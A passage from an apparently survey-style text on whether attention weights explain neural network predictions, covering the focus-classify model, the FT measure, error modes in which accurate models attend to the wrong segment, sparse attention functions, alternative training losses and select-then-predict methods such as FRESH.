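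The scores also leave out most of the attention. In a diagnostic test on 78 examples, only 17 percent of the weight went to the source sentence, while 81 percent went to other parts of the prompt, such as the instructions and the translation already accepted. A grid showing only the source words would look like a clean alignment and omit everything else the heads attended to. Using all 336 heads instead of the best eight barely changed the quality of the German translations and added about a tenth of a second of delay, so the practical benefit of sharper alignment was modest.

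Other recent work identifies heads by their effect on the output rather than by which words they attend to. *Translation Heads* (2026) separates heads that help determine the output language from heads that help convey the meaning of the source. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) estimates each head's effect on translation in 56 directions and finds that largely the same heads matter in all of them, with Hebrew and Hindi differing most from the other languages.

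Switching off the ten heads that most helped translation also weakened the models' preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages tested. Some of these heads may therefore help make words agree with one another, and a score for finding the matching source word would not measure that contribution.

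## How an accurate model can attend to the wrong segment

In captioning and translation, people or alignment software had to mark the correct segment, and their choices were open to dispute. The mosaics of selective dependence classification avoid this problem because the program that generates each input also places the foreground segment, so the correct segment is known. On such data, Pandey and colleagues trained models that classified every input correctly but gave a background segment the largest weight about a third of the time.

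### A focus function and a classifier

Their focus-classify attention model has two parts. A focus function *f* scores each of the *m* segments, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights, $\alpha_1(x)$ to $\alpha_m(x)$. A classifier *g* receives the weighted sum of the segments, and a second softmax turns its outputs into class probabilities:

$$h(x) = \text{softmax}\Big(g\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j(x)\, x_j\Big)\Big)$$

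The basic version has no encoder and takes the weighted sum of the segments themselves. If its weights are misleading, the cause can't be annotations that mix information from several segments.

Training adjusts *f* and *g* together to predict the labels and never uses the foreground position $i^*$. Afterwards, the experimenter can use that position to calculate FT (for "focus true"), the share of inputs on which the foreground segment scores higher than every background segment:

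$$FT[f] = P\Big(f(x_{i^*}) > \max_{j \neq i^*} f(x_j)\Big)$$

With nine segments, random scores would give an FT of about 11 percent. Pandey and colleagues propose FT as an objective measure of interpretability, though only for this kind of task and model.

### Right answers with an FT of 50 percent

Suppose each input has three segments, each a single number. Background segments are 0, and the foreground segment is 3 for class A and −3 for class B. The two classes are equally common. The focus function is *f*(*x*) = *x*, so larger numbers get larger weights.

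| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 3, 0, 0 | −3, 0, 0 |
| Weights | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 |
| Attended value | 2.73 | −0.07 |

A classifier that outputs A when the attended value is above 1, and B otherwise, is always right. But the foreground segment has the highest score only for class A, so FT is 50 percent.

This model has learned to answer B whenever none of the three segments is a 3. If a 0 replaces the −3 in a class B input, the attended value becomes 0 and the answer is still B. If a 3 replaces any one of the three segments, the answer becomes A. For class B inputs, the foreground segment therefore matters no more to the answer than either background segment, so the model lacks the selective dependence that the task has.

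Test accuracy cannot reveal that a model attends to the wrong segment, just as it could not reveal that a network identified planes by elimination. Such a model differs from one that attends to the right segment only on inputs that never occur in the task, such as one with no foreground. These inputs can matter in practice because data change after training.

However, the answer alone can exaggerate the problem. With only two possible answers, any classifier must label an all-background input A or B, and removing the foreground segment from an input of whichever class it picks won't change the answer. Probabilities are more informative. Suppose the classifier gives A a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-5(v-1)})$, where *v* is the attended value. Replacing the 3 with a 0 lowers the probability of A from almost 1 to 0.007, whereas replacing the −3 with a 0 lowers the probability of B only from 0.995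 to 0.993.

### One class treated as background

Pandey and colleagues describe three error modes, or ways an accurate model can focus on the wrong segment. They produced each by training a model on 200 inputs of nine segments, where every segment was a point in the plane. All three models reached 100 percent accuracy.

| Error mode | Foreground classes | Focus function | Classifier | FT | Could the focus function have been right? |
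|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class treated as background | 3 | Linear | Linear | About 67% | Yes |
| Two errors that cancel | 3 | Linear | Linear | About 67% | No |
| Classifier reads the blend | 6 | Linear | Small neural network | About 70% | Yes |

In the experiment that resembles the worked example, two of the classes scored above the background and the third scored below it, so the third class's attended point was mostly a blend of background points. That blend was far enough from the attended points of the other two classes for straight boundaries to separate all three. Linear functions with perfect accuracy and perfect FT existed for these data, but training did not find them. Pandey and colleagues point out that such a model's attention weights might suggest that it classified an image as a dog because of a patch of blue sky.

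The output for the neglected class probably depended little on its foreground segment. Pandey and colleagues measured accuracy and FT but did not replace any segments, so their experiment can't confirm this. Even a small weight on the foreground could have shifted the blend enough to affect the answer.

Other kinds of network also learn to treat one class as the default. The network in *DT+GNN* (2022) classifies graphs (sets of points joined by links) using decision trees, so people can read its rules. On a task where every graph contains either a house shape or a cycle, it learned to recognize only houses and classified the rest as cycles. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compares methods for explaining such networks. On one of its tasks, the explanations were much better for one class than for the other. The paper suggests that a network may predict a class because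 it finds no evidence for the alternative.

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, designed a direct test of this. In multiple instance learning, a bag should be positive only because it contains a positive instance. They added an easily recognized bait instance to every negative training bag, so a model could learn either to look for positive instances or to answer "positive" whenever the bait was missing. In the test data, they moved the bait to the positive bags, which should not affect a model that looks for positive instances.

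Four of the five popular models tested had 100 percent accuracy on the training data and 0 percent on the test data. One of the four used the pooling layer on which Ilse and colleagues built their attention model. The fifth model barely learned the training data. Two less widely used models that detect positive instances scored above 99 percent.

The bait was deliberately easier to detect than the real signal, so these results show what the models can learn, but not how often they learn it from ordinary data. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a model is sound, because one older method passed even though its design does not account for the rule that a positive instance must be present.

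### Two errors that cancel

In the worked example, no linear focus function can be right for both classes. The background value 0 lies between −3 and 3, so a linear function that scores one class above the background must score the other below it. A curved function such as $x^2$ would score both above the background. Pandey and colleagues built a two-dimensional version of this problem, in which no linear function could separate the foreground from the background. The focus function therefore had to be wrong for some inputs, but training produced a classifier that compensated for its errors.

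The classifier then determines whether the output still depends on the foreground segment. If the focus function in the worked example is 0.3*x*, the attended value is 1.65 for class A and −0.51 for class B. In class B, the foreground segment gets a weight of 0.17 and each background segment gets 0.42. A threshold of −0.25 classifies every input correctly. Replacing the −3 with a 0 changes the answer from B to A, but replacing the 3 with a 0 leaves the answer at A. The largest weight is therefore on the foreground segment in class A, where removing that segment doesn't change the answer, and on the background segments in class B, where removing the foreground segment does.

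Moving the threshold back to 1 keeps every answer correct and every weight the same, but reverses which class depends on its foreground segment. The weights therefore cannot show which of the two classifiers the model uses.

A poor pairing can also persist when a better one exists. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) studies systems in which a generator selects some of the text and a predictor receives only that selection. Suppose one of two sentences is more informative about the label, but the generator starts out selecting the other. The predictor learns to use only that sentence and makes large errors when given the better one, so training does not push the generator to switch. The system's output then depends on the less informative sentence.

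In such systems, the selection itself can also reveal the answer. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes a scheme in which the generator selects a comma for one class and a full stop for the other, so the predictor can be highly accurate without receiving any meaningful words. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated the effect with L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together. When limited to one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, L2X identified the digit with 96 percent accuracy. A single pixel contains far too little information for this, but the selector had access to the whole image and could signal the digit through its choice of pixel.

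A missing segment can also be a signal. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector rewarded for showing as few features as possible can replace the temperature with 0 on every warm day. The predictor learns that 0 means "warm", so on exactly the days when the shop sells ice cream, the system appears not to use the temperature.

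Ellinson and colleagues proved that a system can hide such a feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range, without losing accuracy. In their tests, the feature had two equally common ranges, so a system could hide it half the time. L2X marked the feature as important in about 58 percent of cases, and a similar method called INVASE in about 51 percent. When they replaced hidden features with random realistic values instead of zeros, their own method marked the feature as important in a median of 100 percent of cases.

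The attended value of −0.07 in the worked example acts much like the zero on a warm day, because the classifier predicts B when the value isn't large. But the shop's prediction still depends on the temperature, since the selector has to read it before hiding it. The B segment has no such special role in the worked example.

The focus-classify model is less able to use these codes because it scores each segment separately. The sentiment of the rest of a review can affect a comma's score only if an encoder has already mixed information about the review into the comma's annotation.

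### A classifier that reads the blend

A model can also solve the worked example without focusing on any segment. If *f* is 0 for every segment, each segment has a weight of one third, and the attended value is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, so a classifier with a threshold of 0 is always right. FT is 0 percent because no segment scores higher than the others.

Yet the output depends entirely on the foreground segment, because the zeros add nothing to the sum. If the probability of A is $1/(1 + e^{-5v})$, replacing either class's foreground segment with a 0 lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.993 to 0.5. The model uses the right segment, but its attention weights don't show where that segment is.

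In Pandey and colleagues' version, the classifier was a small neural network that could draw curved boundaries between six classes. It learned to distinguish the blended inputs before the focus function had learned to find the foreground. The final focus function favored background segments for three of the classes, although a simple linear function would have been right for all six. Assuming the focus function was always right for the other three classes, FT would have been 50 percent if it had scored a background segment highest on every input from these three. The reported 70 percent implies that it still scored the foreground highest on roughly 40 percent of those inputs.

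Vashisht and Ramaswamy explain why training can leave attention only partly on the foreground segment. They fixed the weight on that segment at a value α and trained only the classifier. With soft attention, the training loss (the penalty for giving the correct class a low probability) could fall almost to zero even when α was well below 1.

A simplified version of their task shows how. Each class has a single possible foreground vector of length one, at right angles to the other classes' vectors and to all background segments. For *C* classes, their formulas imply a loss of

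$$\ln\big(1 + (C-1)e^{-\alpha\mu}\big)$$

where μ measures the size of the classifier's parameters. Since α and μ appear only as a product, doubling μ reduces the loss exactly as much as doubling α. With three classes and μ = 10, a foreground weight of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.013, and a weight of 1 gives 0.0001. Perfect focus would therefore improve the loss by very little, although the model puts half its weight on the background.

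Poor focus is not inevitable. Vashisht and Ramaswamy proved that in this simplified task, the foreground weight rises towards 1 if both parts start with all parameters at zero and train together on the exact average loss. But real training stops after a limited time, and by then the training signal for improving the focus may have become very small.

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, found similar failures in multiple instance learning. For each of several tasks, they picked the five most accurate model designs and trained each one 100 times from different random starting points. They scored each trained model by how often it gave a key instance more weight than an unimportant one, so a score of 0.5 is chance. On the simplest task, every model reached 100 percent accuracy on validation data. The average score was 0.75, but about 5 percent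 of the models scored below 0.65. Some of the low-scoring models gave nearly equal weights to most instances.

The design of that task made equal weights good enough. Each bag contained 250 instances, about half of them key instances if the bag was positive. Each instance had four numbers, which averaged 0 for unimportant instances and 1 for key ones. A plain average over a bag is therefore about 0.5 for each number if the bag is positive and 0 if it is negative, while chance moves these averages by only about 0.07. With so many key instances, no small part of the bag is needed, so the task doesn't satisfy selective dependence. Still, the results confirm that accuracy alone cannot identify the models with misleading weights, and that the same model design can produce good or bad weights depending on the random start.

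### What a high FT establishes

Pandey and colleagues argue that a high FT gives users confidence in the weights as an explanation. They also take it as a sign that the model bases its decision on the foreground segment, and they say gradient-based explanation methods lack this guarantee.

FT depends on the focus function but not on the classifier, so it cannot support that guarantee. Suppose the focus function in the worked example is $x^2$. The foreground segment then has the highest score for both classes and receives 99.98 percent of the weight, so FT is 100 percent. With the threshold still at 1, the classifier is always right. But if we replace the −3 with 0, the model still answers B, and by the earlier formula the probability of B falls only from almost 1 to 0.993. So the model still treats B as the absence of A, even though its weights are on the correct segment for every input.

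A weaker version of the claim holds. If nearly all the attention weight is on the foreground segment, the classifier receives almost nothing else, so replacing one background segment with another can hardly affect the output. The foreground segment is then sufficient for the answer, though it may not be necessary.

FT does not guarantee even this much, because it depends only on which segment scores highest. In a mosaic of nine photographs, if the foreground has a weight of 0.12 and each of the others has 0.11, the result counts as a success even though 88 percent of the weight is on the background. Vashisht and Ramaswamy's stricter measure counts an input only if the foreground weight and the probability of the correct class are both high. On mosaics of five photographs, their soft-attention model was right for 75.3 percent of inputs but met the stricter standard for only 37.1 percent.

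An average FT can also hide failures concentrated in one class. The model that treated one of its three classes as background had an overall FT of about 67 percent, but its FT for that class would be close to zero. A user who sees a prediction of that class therefore has almost no reason to trust the attention weights. Calculating FT separately for each class would reveal this.

A low FT is equally hard to interpret. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes work by Faber and colleagues on graph networks that output a default class unless they find evidence for another. An explanation that leaves out the default class's characteristic pattern disagrees with the ground truth but may describe the network correctly, because the network never used that pattern.

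Calculating FT requires knowing where the foreground segment is in each test input, and most real data don't include this information. If people label the positions in a sample, a high FT on that sample applies only to similar inputs. Testing whether the model needs a segment doesn't require position labels, but it does require knowing what typical background looks like.

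## Training methods that change which segment is attended

Ordinary training rewards correct labels, so once a model is accurate, training does little to correct misplaced attention weights. To address this, researchers have changed the function that turns scores into weights, changed the loss that training minimizes, marked the correct region in the training data, or withheld the unselected input from the classifier.

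### Concentrating the weights

Pandey and colleagues noticed that when an accurate model focused on the wrong segment, it usually spread its weight over several segments. This suggested that training the model to concentrate its weight on one or a few segments might shift that weight to the foreground segment, without using position labels.

An entropy penalty keeps the softmax and adds a term to the training loss:

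$$-\lambda \sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the weights. It is zero when one segment has all the weight and largest when all segments have equal weights. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Sparsemax replaces the softmax altogether. Martins and Astudillo introduced it in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). Given a list of scores *z*, it returns the closest valid list of weights:

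$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \|p - z\|^2$$

Here Δ is the set of lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the results sum to one. Unlike softmax, it can give a segment a weight of exactly zero.

Spherical softmax divides each squared score by the sum of the squares:

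$$\alpha_i = \frac{z_i^2}{\sum_j z_j^2}$$

The next table applies all three functions to the invented scores from the translation of "the black cat".

| Segment | Score | Softmax | Sparsemax | Spherical softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.042 | 0 | 0 |
| black | 1 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.1 |
| cat | 3 | 0.844 | 1 | 0.9 |

Sparsemax gives all the weight to the top segment if its score leads by at least 1. With scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, the weights are 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Spherical softmax ignores the sign of a score, so a score of −3 receives as much weight as a score of 3.

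Concentrated weights can still be on the wrong segment. In the earlier example with segments −3, 0 and 0 for class B, the focus function *f*(*x*) = *x* scores the foreground lowest. Sparsemax then gives the foreground a weight of exactly 0 and each background segment 0.5. The attended value is therefore 0, and a classifier with a threshold of 1 still correctly predicts B. Spherical softmax happens to avoid this error here because it squares the scores, which gives the foreground segment all the weight in both classes.

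Sparsemax limits how many classes an accurate model can neglect. With softmax, even a small weight on the foreground can change the blend enough to identify the class. Sparsemax can give the foreground zero weight, so that it adds nothing to the blend. If this happened for two classes, the classifier would receive much the same blend of background segments for both, making them hard to tell apart.

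### Results on the mosaics

Pandey and colleagues compared these methods on mosaics of nine CIFAR-10 photographs, using 10,000 mosaics for testing. They also trained a model with hard attention, which predicts the label from the highest-scoring photograph alone. In one version of each model, attention combined the photographs, and in the other it combined features from the sixth layer of the focus network, which is closer to practical attention models. FT is again the percentage of inputs on which the foreground segment scores highest.

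| Method | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: FT | Deeper features: accuracy | Deeper features: FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 95.1 | 86.2 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8 | 80.0 | 95.4 | 83.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 95.1 | 91.3 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 74.5 | 86.5 |

All the soft methods were about 95 percent accurate. When attention combined the photographs, sparsemax and spherical softmax raised FT by more than 11 points, while the entropy penalty made almost no difference. When it combined deeper features, sparsemax did slightly worse than softmax, and only spherical softmax did clearly better. These figures are averages of two or three training runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

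More concentrated attention weights alone don't explain the gains. The entropy penalty lowered the weights' average entropy from 1.03 to 0.81 without improving FT. Spherical softmax improved FT even though its weights had slightly higher entropy than those of ordinary softmax (1.06 against 1.03 on photographs, and 1.27 against 1.13 on deeper features). The benefit may come from how spherical softmax affects training rather than from how sparse the final weights are.

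The gains also did not appear on a second dataset, in which every segment was a point in the plane. When attention combined the points themselves, FT was 77.8 percent for softmax, 77.1 for sparsemax and 71.8 for spherical softmax. With deeper features, all the soft methods scored between 87 and 89 percent.

For hard attention on this dataset, Pandey and colleagues report an FT of 12.1 percent, close to the 11 percent expected by chance, and an accuracy of 97.3 percent. These figures are incompatible if the model predicts from its top segment alone. When such a model selects a background segment, it gives the same answer for a given set of background segments whatever the foreground class is, so it is right for at most one class in three. Accuracy can therefore exceed FT by at most 33 points, to about 45 percent. Either the FT figure is wrong or the model made its predictions in some other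 way.

### Sparse weights over mixed annotations

In these mosaic models, each weight applies to one photograph or to features computed from it alone. Most text models attend to annotations that already combine several words, so a few annotations need not correspond to a few words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues examined this on three text classification tasks in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021). They estimated the importance of each word and annotation from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in either. They calculated rank correlations between these estimates and the attention weights.

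On film reviews, switching a recurrent model from softmax to sparsemax raised the correlation between attention and the importance of the annotations from 0.77 to 0.98, but lowered the correlation between attention and the importance of the words from 0.36 to 0.31. In a small transformer, the first correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.92 and the second fell from 0.67 to 0.44. The near-perfect correlation with the annotations is partly automatic, since an annotation with zero weight adds nothing to the context vector. This correlation also doesn't show which words contributed information to the annotations the model used.

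Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity may make attention less useful for understanding a model, but their results are mixed. On a dataset of shorter reviews, sparsity raised the correlation between the recurrent model's attention and word importance from 0.25 to 0.45. They suggest that sparse attention encourages networks to mix more words into each annotation, but by their measure, sparsemax annotations were slightly less mixed in five of six comparisons. They also say that importance spreads over more words as attention becomes sparser, although the negative correlations they report imply the opposite. They cite an earlier study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity made attention more useful for explaining predictions.

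Language models have many layers of attention, so a short list of weights in one layer explains little unless the other layers are sparse too. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained existing models to use as few connections between tokens as possible while keeping the prediction loss close to that of the original model. They multiplied each softmax weight by a gate that is either 0 (shut) or 1 (open), and trained the model to minimize the expected number of open gates.

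GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, kept only 0.22 percent of its connections, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent. Both predicted text almost as well as before. The gates act after the softmax, so the remaining weights no longer have to sum to one, and a head can attend to nothing. In GPT-2, each head averaged far less than one open connection per token.

The retrained GPT-2 was easier to analyze. On a task that required it to repeat a string of letters, nine heads accounted for 90 percent of its preference for the correct letter, compared with 61 heads in the original. These nine heads explain the retrained model, but the original may copy letters in a different way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need for this extra training as the method's limitation. Draye and colleagues warn against treating the sparse connections as complete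 explanations.

### Three training losses

Another approach is to change what training rewards. Vashisht and Ramaswamy compared three losses for models with a focus function and a classifier. Let $p_y(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label *y* when it receives *x*, which may be a single segment or a blend:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\log p_y\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j x_j\Big)$$

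$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log p_y(x_j)$$

$$L_{\text{marginal}} = -\log \sum_j \alpha_j\, p_y(x_j)$$

Soft attention blends the segments and classifies the result, whereas hard attention and the marginal loss classify each segment separately. Hard attention averages the segments' losses, while the marginal loss averages their probabilities for the correct label before taking the logarithm. If exactly one hidden segment determines the label, the marginal loss is the standard one from statistics, because it measures the probability the model assigns to the correct label when that segment is unknown.

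Suppose two segments have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 from the first and 0.1 from the second. The marginal loss is

$$-\ln(0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1) = -\ln 0.58 \approx 0.54$$

and the hard loss is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.9 + 0.4 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.98$$

The hard loss is higher because it penalizes the second segment heavily for predicting the wrong label, even though the first segment may be the one that matters. The two losses are equal if one segment has all the weight. These probabilities alone don't determine the soft loss, which depends on how the classifier responds to the blend. With two classes and a linear classifier, the soft loss would be about 0.50.

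Soft attention also needs much less computation. It runs the classifier once per input, while the other losses need one run per segment. The computation those losses need grows quickly if the model makes several choices in a row. Vashisht and Ramaswamy point out that a five-word caption for an image with 196 segments has 196⁵ possible alignments, or about 290 billion. Hard attention can avoid the full calculation by sampling, but the marginal loss is harder to approximate.

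### Why soft attention stalls and hard attention starts slowly

Once the classifier can recognize the classes from blends of segments, soft attention's loss can be close to zero even with half the attention weight on the background, as the earlier calculation showed.

Hard attention doesn't allow this shortcut, because the classifier receives each background segment separately and the same kind of background occurs with every label. With three equally common classes, the classifier's best prediction on a background segment is a probability of one third for each class. A foreground weight of 0.5 therefore leaves an average loss of at least 0.5 × ln 3, or about 0.55, however good the classifier is. Reducing the loss further requires moving weight to the foreground.

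The strength of this incentive can be measured by how fast the loss falls as the foreground weight α rises. In the simplified task with a single foreground vector per class, the incentives for soft and hard attention are

$$\text{soft: } \frac{\mu(C-1)}{e^{\alpha\mu} + C - 1} \qquad \text{hard: } \ln(C\beta)$$

where *C* is the number of classes, μ measures the size of the classifier's parameters, and β is the probability of the correct class given the foreground segment alone. The next table evaluates these formulas, and the corresponding one for the marginal loss, for three classes.

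| Foreground weight α | Classifier size μ | Soft | Hard | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.002 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

In the first row, soft attention provides the strongest training signal for improving focus. By the second row, that signal has almost disappeared, although a tenth of the weight is still on the background. The hard and marginal losses still provide a signal for better focus.

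Hard attention's problem comes earlier, while the classifier is still poor. If all segments start with equal weights, background segments, whose labels are effectively random, supply 80 percent of the classifier's training signal when there are five segments and 95 percent when there are 20. The classifier therefore improves slowly, and until it can recognize the foreground classes, β stays close to 1/*C* and the incentive close to zero. When Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the foreground weight at a small value in experiments with photographs, hard attention's loss barely fell.

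The trained models had the corresponding faults. Soft attention produced confident labels but often divided its weight among segments. Hard attention tended to produce confident segment choices, right or wrong, and much less confident labels. The marginal loss usually produced confident predictions of both.

### Soft attention first, then hard

Vashisht and Ramaswamy proposed a hybrid method that trains a model first with soft attention and then with the hard loss. The soft stage produces a classifier that can recognize the foreground, and the hard stage lets the focus function keep improving.

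They evaluated it with the strict measure mentioned earlier, which requires high confidence (a threshold of 0.8 in most experiments) in both the correct segment and the correct class. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of inputs that met this standard and the second is the accuracy. All methods had the same computing time.

| Task | Soft | Hard | Hybrid | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
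| CIFAR-10, 5 segments | 37.1 / 75.3 | 37.8 / 63.3 | 59.0 / 76.6 | 62.0 / 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 segments | 23.8 / 65.2 | 1.9 / 42.1 | 38.2 / 66.0 | 47.2 / 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 segments | 79.2 / 83.2 | 13.6 / 46.6 | 83.2 / 80.0 | 77.5 / 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 segments | 67.0 / 72.2 | 1.7 / 8.2 | 66.8 / 71.0 | 66.5 / 69.0 |
| HateXplain, plain word vectors | 4.6 / 51.6 | 2.7 / 54.3 | 21.6 / 54.6 | 22.6 / 54.6 |
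| HateXplain, with self-attention | 9.2 / 49.6 | 23.4 / 49.8 | 24.6 / 49.0 | 19.2 / 44.7 |

The hybrid helped on the CIFAR-10 mosaics, where it came close to the marginal loss with five segments and did substantially better than soft attention with 20. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, it didn't help with 20 segments. With five, the strict measure rose from 79.2 to 83.2 percent while accuracy fell from 83.2 to 80.0. Any input that meets the strict standard is also classified correctly, so the hybrid's strict score of 83.2 and accuracy of 80.0 can't describe the same predictions.

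HateXplain is a collection of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, in which people have highlighted the words that justify each label. The hybrid put enough weight on the highlighted words far more often than soft attention did. When a self-attention layer had already mixed information from different words, the hybrid barely improved on hard attention. Even the best method met the strict measure on less than a quarter of the posts.

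In image captioning, Vashisht and Ramaswamy lowered the threshold to 0.3 because of the many patches and possible words. The hybrid met the standard in 24.2 percent of cases and soft attention in 23.2 percent, while the BLEU-4 score fell from 20.9 to 20.4. The method therefore offers little on the task closest to practical use.

### Variational attention

Deng and colleagues had earlier tried to get the benefits of the marginal loss at a lower cost. In their method, variational attention, the second network mentioned earlier uses the correct output to propose its own weights, $q_j$, and training minimizes

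$$-\sum_j q_j \log p_y(x_j) + \sum_j q_j \log \frac{q_j}{\alpha_j}$$

The second term penalizes differences between the two sets of weights, which also trains the ordinary attention to predict the better-informed network's weights. If *q* equals α, the formula reduces to the hard loss. If *q* gives the exact probabilities given the correct answer, the formula equals the marginal loss. In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, those probabilities are 0.93 and 0.07, and using them reduces the loss from 0.98 to 0.54.

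Deng and colleagues compared the methods on German–English translation and visual question answering. They got these results when they calculated the full sum over segments during training.

| Training method | Translation (BLEU) | Question answering score | Entropy of translation weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 32.8 | 58.9 | 1.24 |
| Hard | 31.4 | 57.6 | 0.05 |
| Marginal | 33.3 | 60.3 | 0.82 |
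| Variational | 33.7 | 58.4 | 0.54 |

Variational attention gave the best translations but was slightly worse than soft attention at answering questions. A version that needed less computation and sampled one source word at a time during training still scored 33.3 on translation. Hard attention had by far the most concentrated weights and the worst scores on both tasks, so concentrated weights again did not guarantee a better choice of segment.

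The second network also produced better alignments in examples where the next word of the translation resolved an ambiguity. But its weights don't explain how the decoder chose a word, because the decoder has neither the next word nor the second network when it translates. Deng and colleagues also doubted that the method would extend to transformers, which compute attention many times for every output word.

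### Training with marked regions

If people have marked the relevant part of each input, training can use their marks directly, as guided alignment does in translation. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to image classifiers, using outlines of the object in each training image. Its "attention" is a heat map from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which areas of an image support a given class. The heat map is not a set of attention weights, and some of the models, such as ResNet, have none.

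For each image, let $h_{\text{in}}$ be the average brightness of the map inside the object's outline and $h_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it. Training minimizes the usual classification loss plus

$$\lambda\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}})$$

averaged over the images. The model therefore gains by making the map brighter on the object and darker elsewhere.

Hundal and colleagues trained six kinds of model on breast ultrasound scans and images of pets and flowers, using either true outlines or approximate regions from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They measured the overlap between each heat map and the true outline as a percentage of the total area the two covered. Models trained with the true outlines averaged 34 to 43 percent on the scans and 67 to 81 percent on the other images. Those trained with CLIP's regions never averaged more than 13 percent.

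The researchers also tested whether the bright areas affected the output. They blacked out pixels, starting with the brightest in the map, and measured the model's confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 39 percent smaller for models trained with true outlines, because their confidence fell faster. When the researchers instead started from a black image and restored the brightest pixels first, the area was 35 percent larger. The new maps therefore more accurately showed which pixels influenced the models. This doesn't show that training changed which pixels the models used, since the comparison models might also have relied on the object without their maps showing it.

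Training with true outlines gave a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, though not always by a significant margin. But training with true outlines beat training with CLIP's regions in only half of the combinations. If the improvement came from directing the models to the object, CLIP's regions should have helped much less, because they produced poor maps. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adding a second training goal of almost any kind.

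### Giving the predictor only the selected text

The methods so far change the weights or the heat map, but the classifier can still use information from elsewhere in the input. Select-then-predict models prevent this by giving the predictor only the words that a selector picks from the full text.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the two networks together. Let $z_t$ be 1 if the selector keeps word *t* and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimizes the prediction error plus

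$$\lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term penalizes long selections and the second penalizes scattered ones. The penalty for two neighboring words from the middle of a review is $2\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, while for two separate words it is $2\lambda_1 + 4\lambda_2$, so the selector tends to choose phrases. As in hard attention, the choice of words is discrete, and training has to estimate its effects by sampling.

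They tested the method on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. People had marked which sentences discussed each aspect in 994 reviews, but the model wasn't trained on these marks. For the appearance rating, 96.3 percent of the words the selector chose came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6 percent for an attention model that selected about the same number of words. The figures were 95.1 and 88.4 percent for smell, and 80.2 and 65.3 percent for palate.

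*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) replaces joint training, which is difficult to get right, with separate steps. The method, FRESH, first trains an ordinary classifier on the full texts. It then scores every word using that classifier's attention weights or gradients, and keeps either the highest-scoring words or the best continuous passage. A new classifier trains on these snippets alone. The original scores don't have to be faithful, because FRESH uses them only to choose the snippets. Jain and colleagues report better predictions than with jointly trained models.

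They call the snippets faithful by construction because the second classifier had no other text to use. Rewriting the rest of the review can't change the prediction as long as the selector still picks the same snippet, a guarantee that attention weights over annotations don't provide. The snippet is sufficient for the predictor, though it may not be necessary if the review repeats the same praise elsewhere.

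The guarantee covers the predictor but not the selector, which reads the whole input. In the earlier example of a selector that signals the class with a comma or a full stop, the predictor depends on the punctuation mark, but the prediction as a whole depends on the words that led the selector to choose it. Lei and colleagues' training objective does not rule this out and even favors it, because it penalizes a single punctuation mark less than a meaningful phrase, and the mark can allow an equally accurate prediction.

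Training doesn't push FRESH's selector towards a code, because the selector isn't rewarded for helping the second classifier, but a code could still arise by accident. Suppose the first classifier tends to attend to the final full stop when a review is negative and to an adjective when it is positive. The second classifier would learn that a full stop means "negative", and FRESH would present the full stop as a faithful explanation. One way to detect this is to change words outside the snippet and run the selector again. If changing "terrible" to "wonderful" makes the selector pick an adjective instead of the full stop, the prediction depended on a word that the explanation left out.

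## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

In 2019, several research groups tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of ordinary text classifiers, and they reached conflicting conclusions. This disagreement was a good reason to design FRESH so that it does not rely on attention weights as explanations.

In most of the experiments, a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences) produces an annotation for each word, and a linear classifier turns the attention-weighted sum of these annotations into a prediction. These networks are much more like the translation encoder of 2014 than like today's language models, so the results may not apply to today's models.

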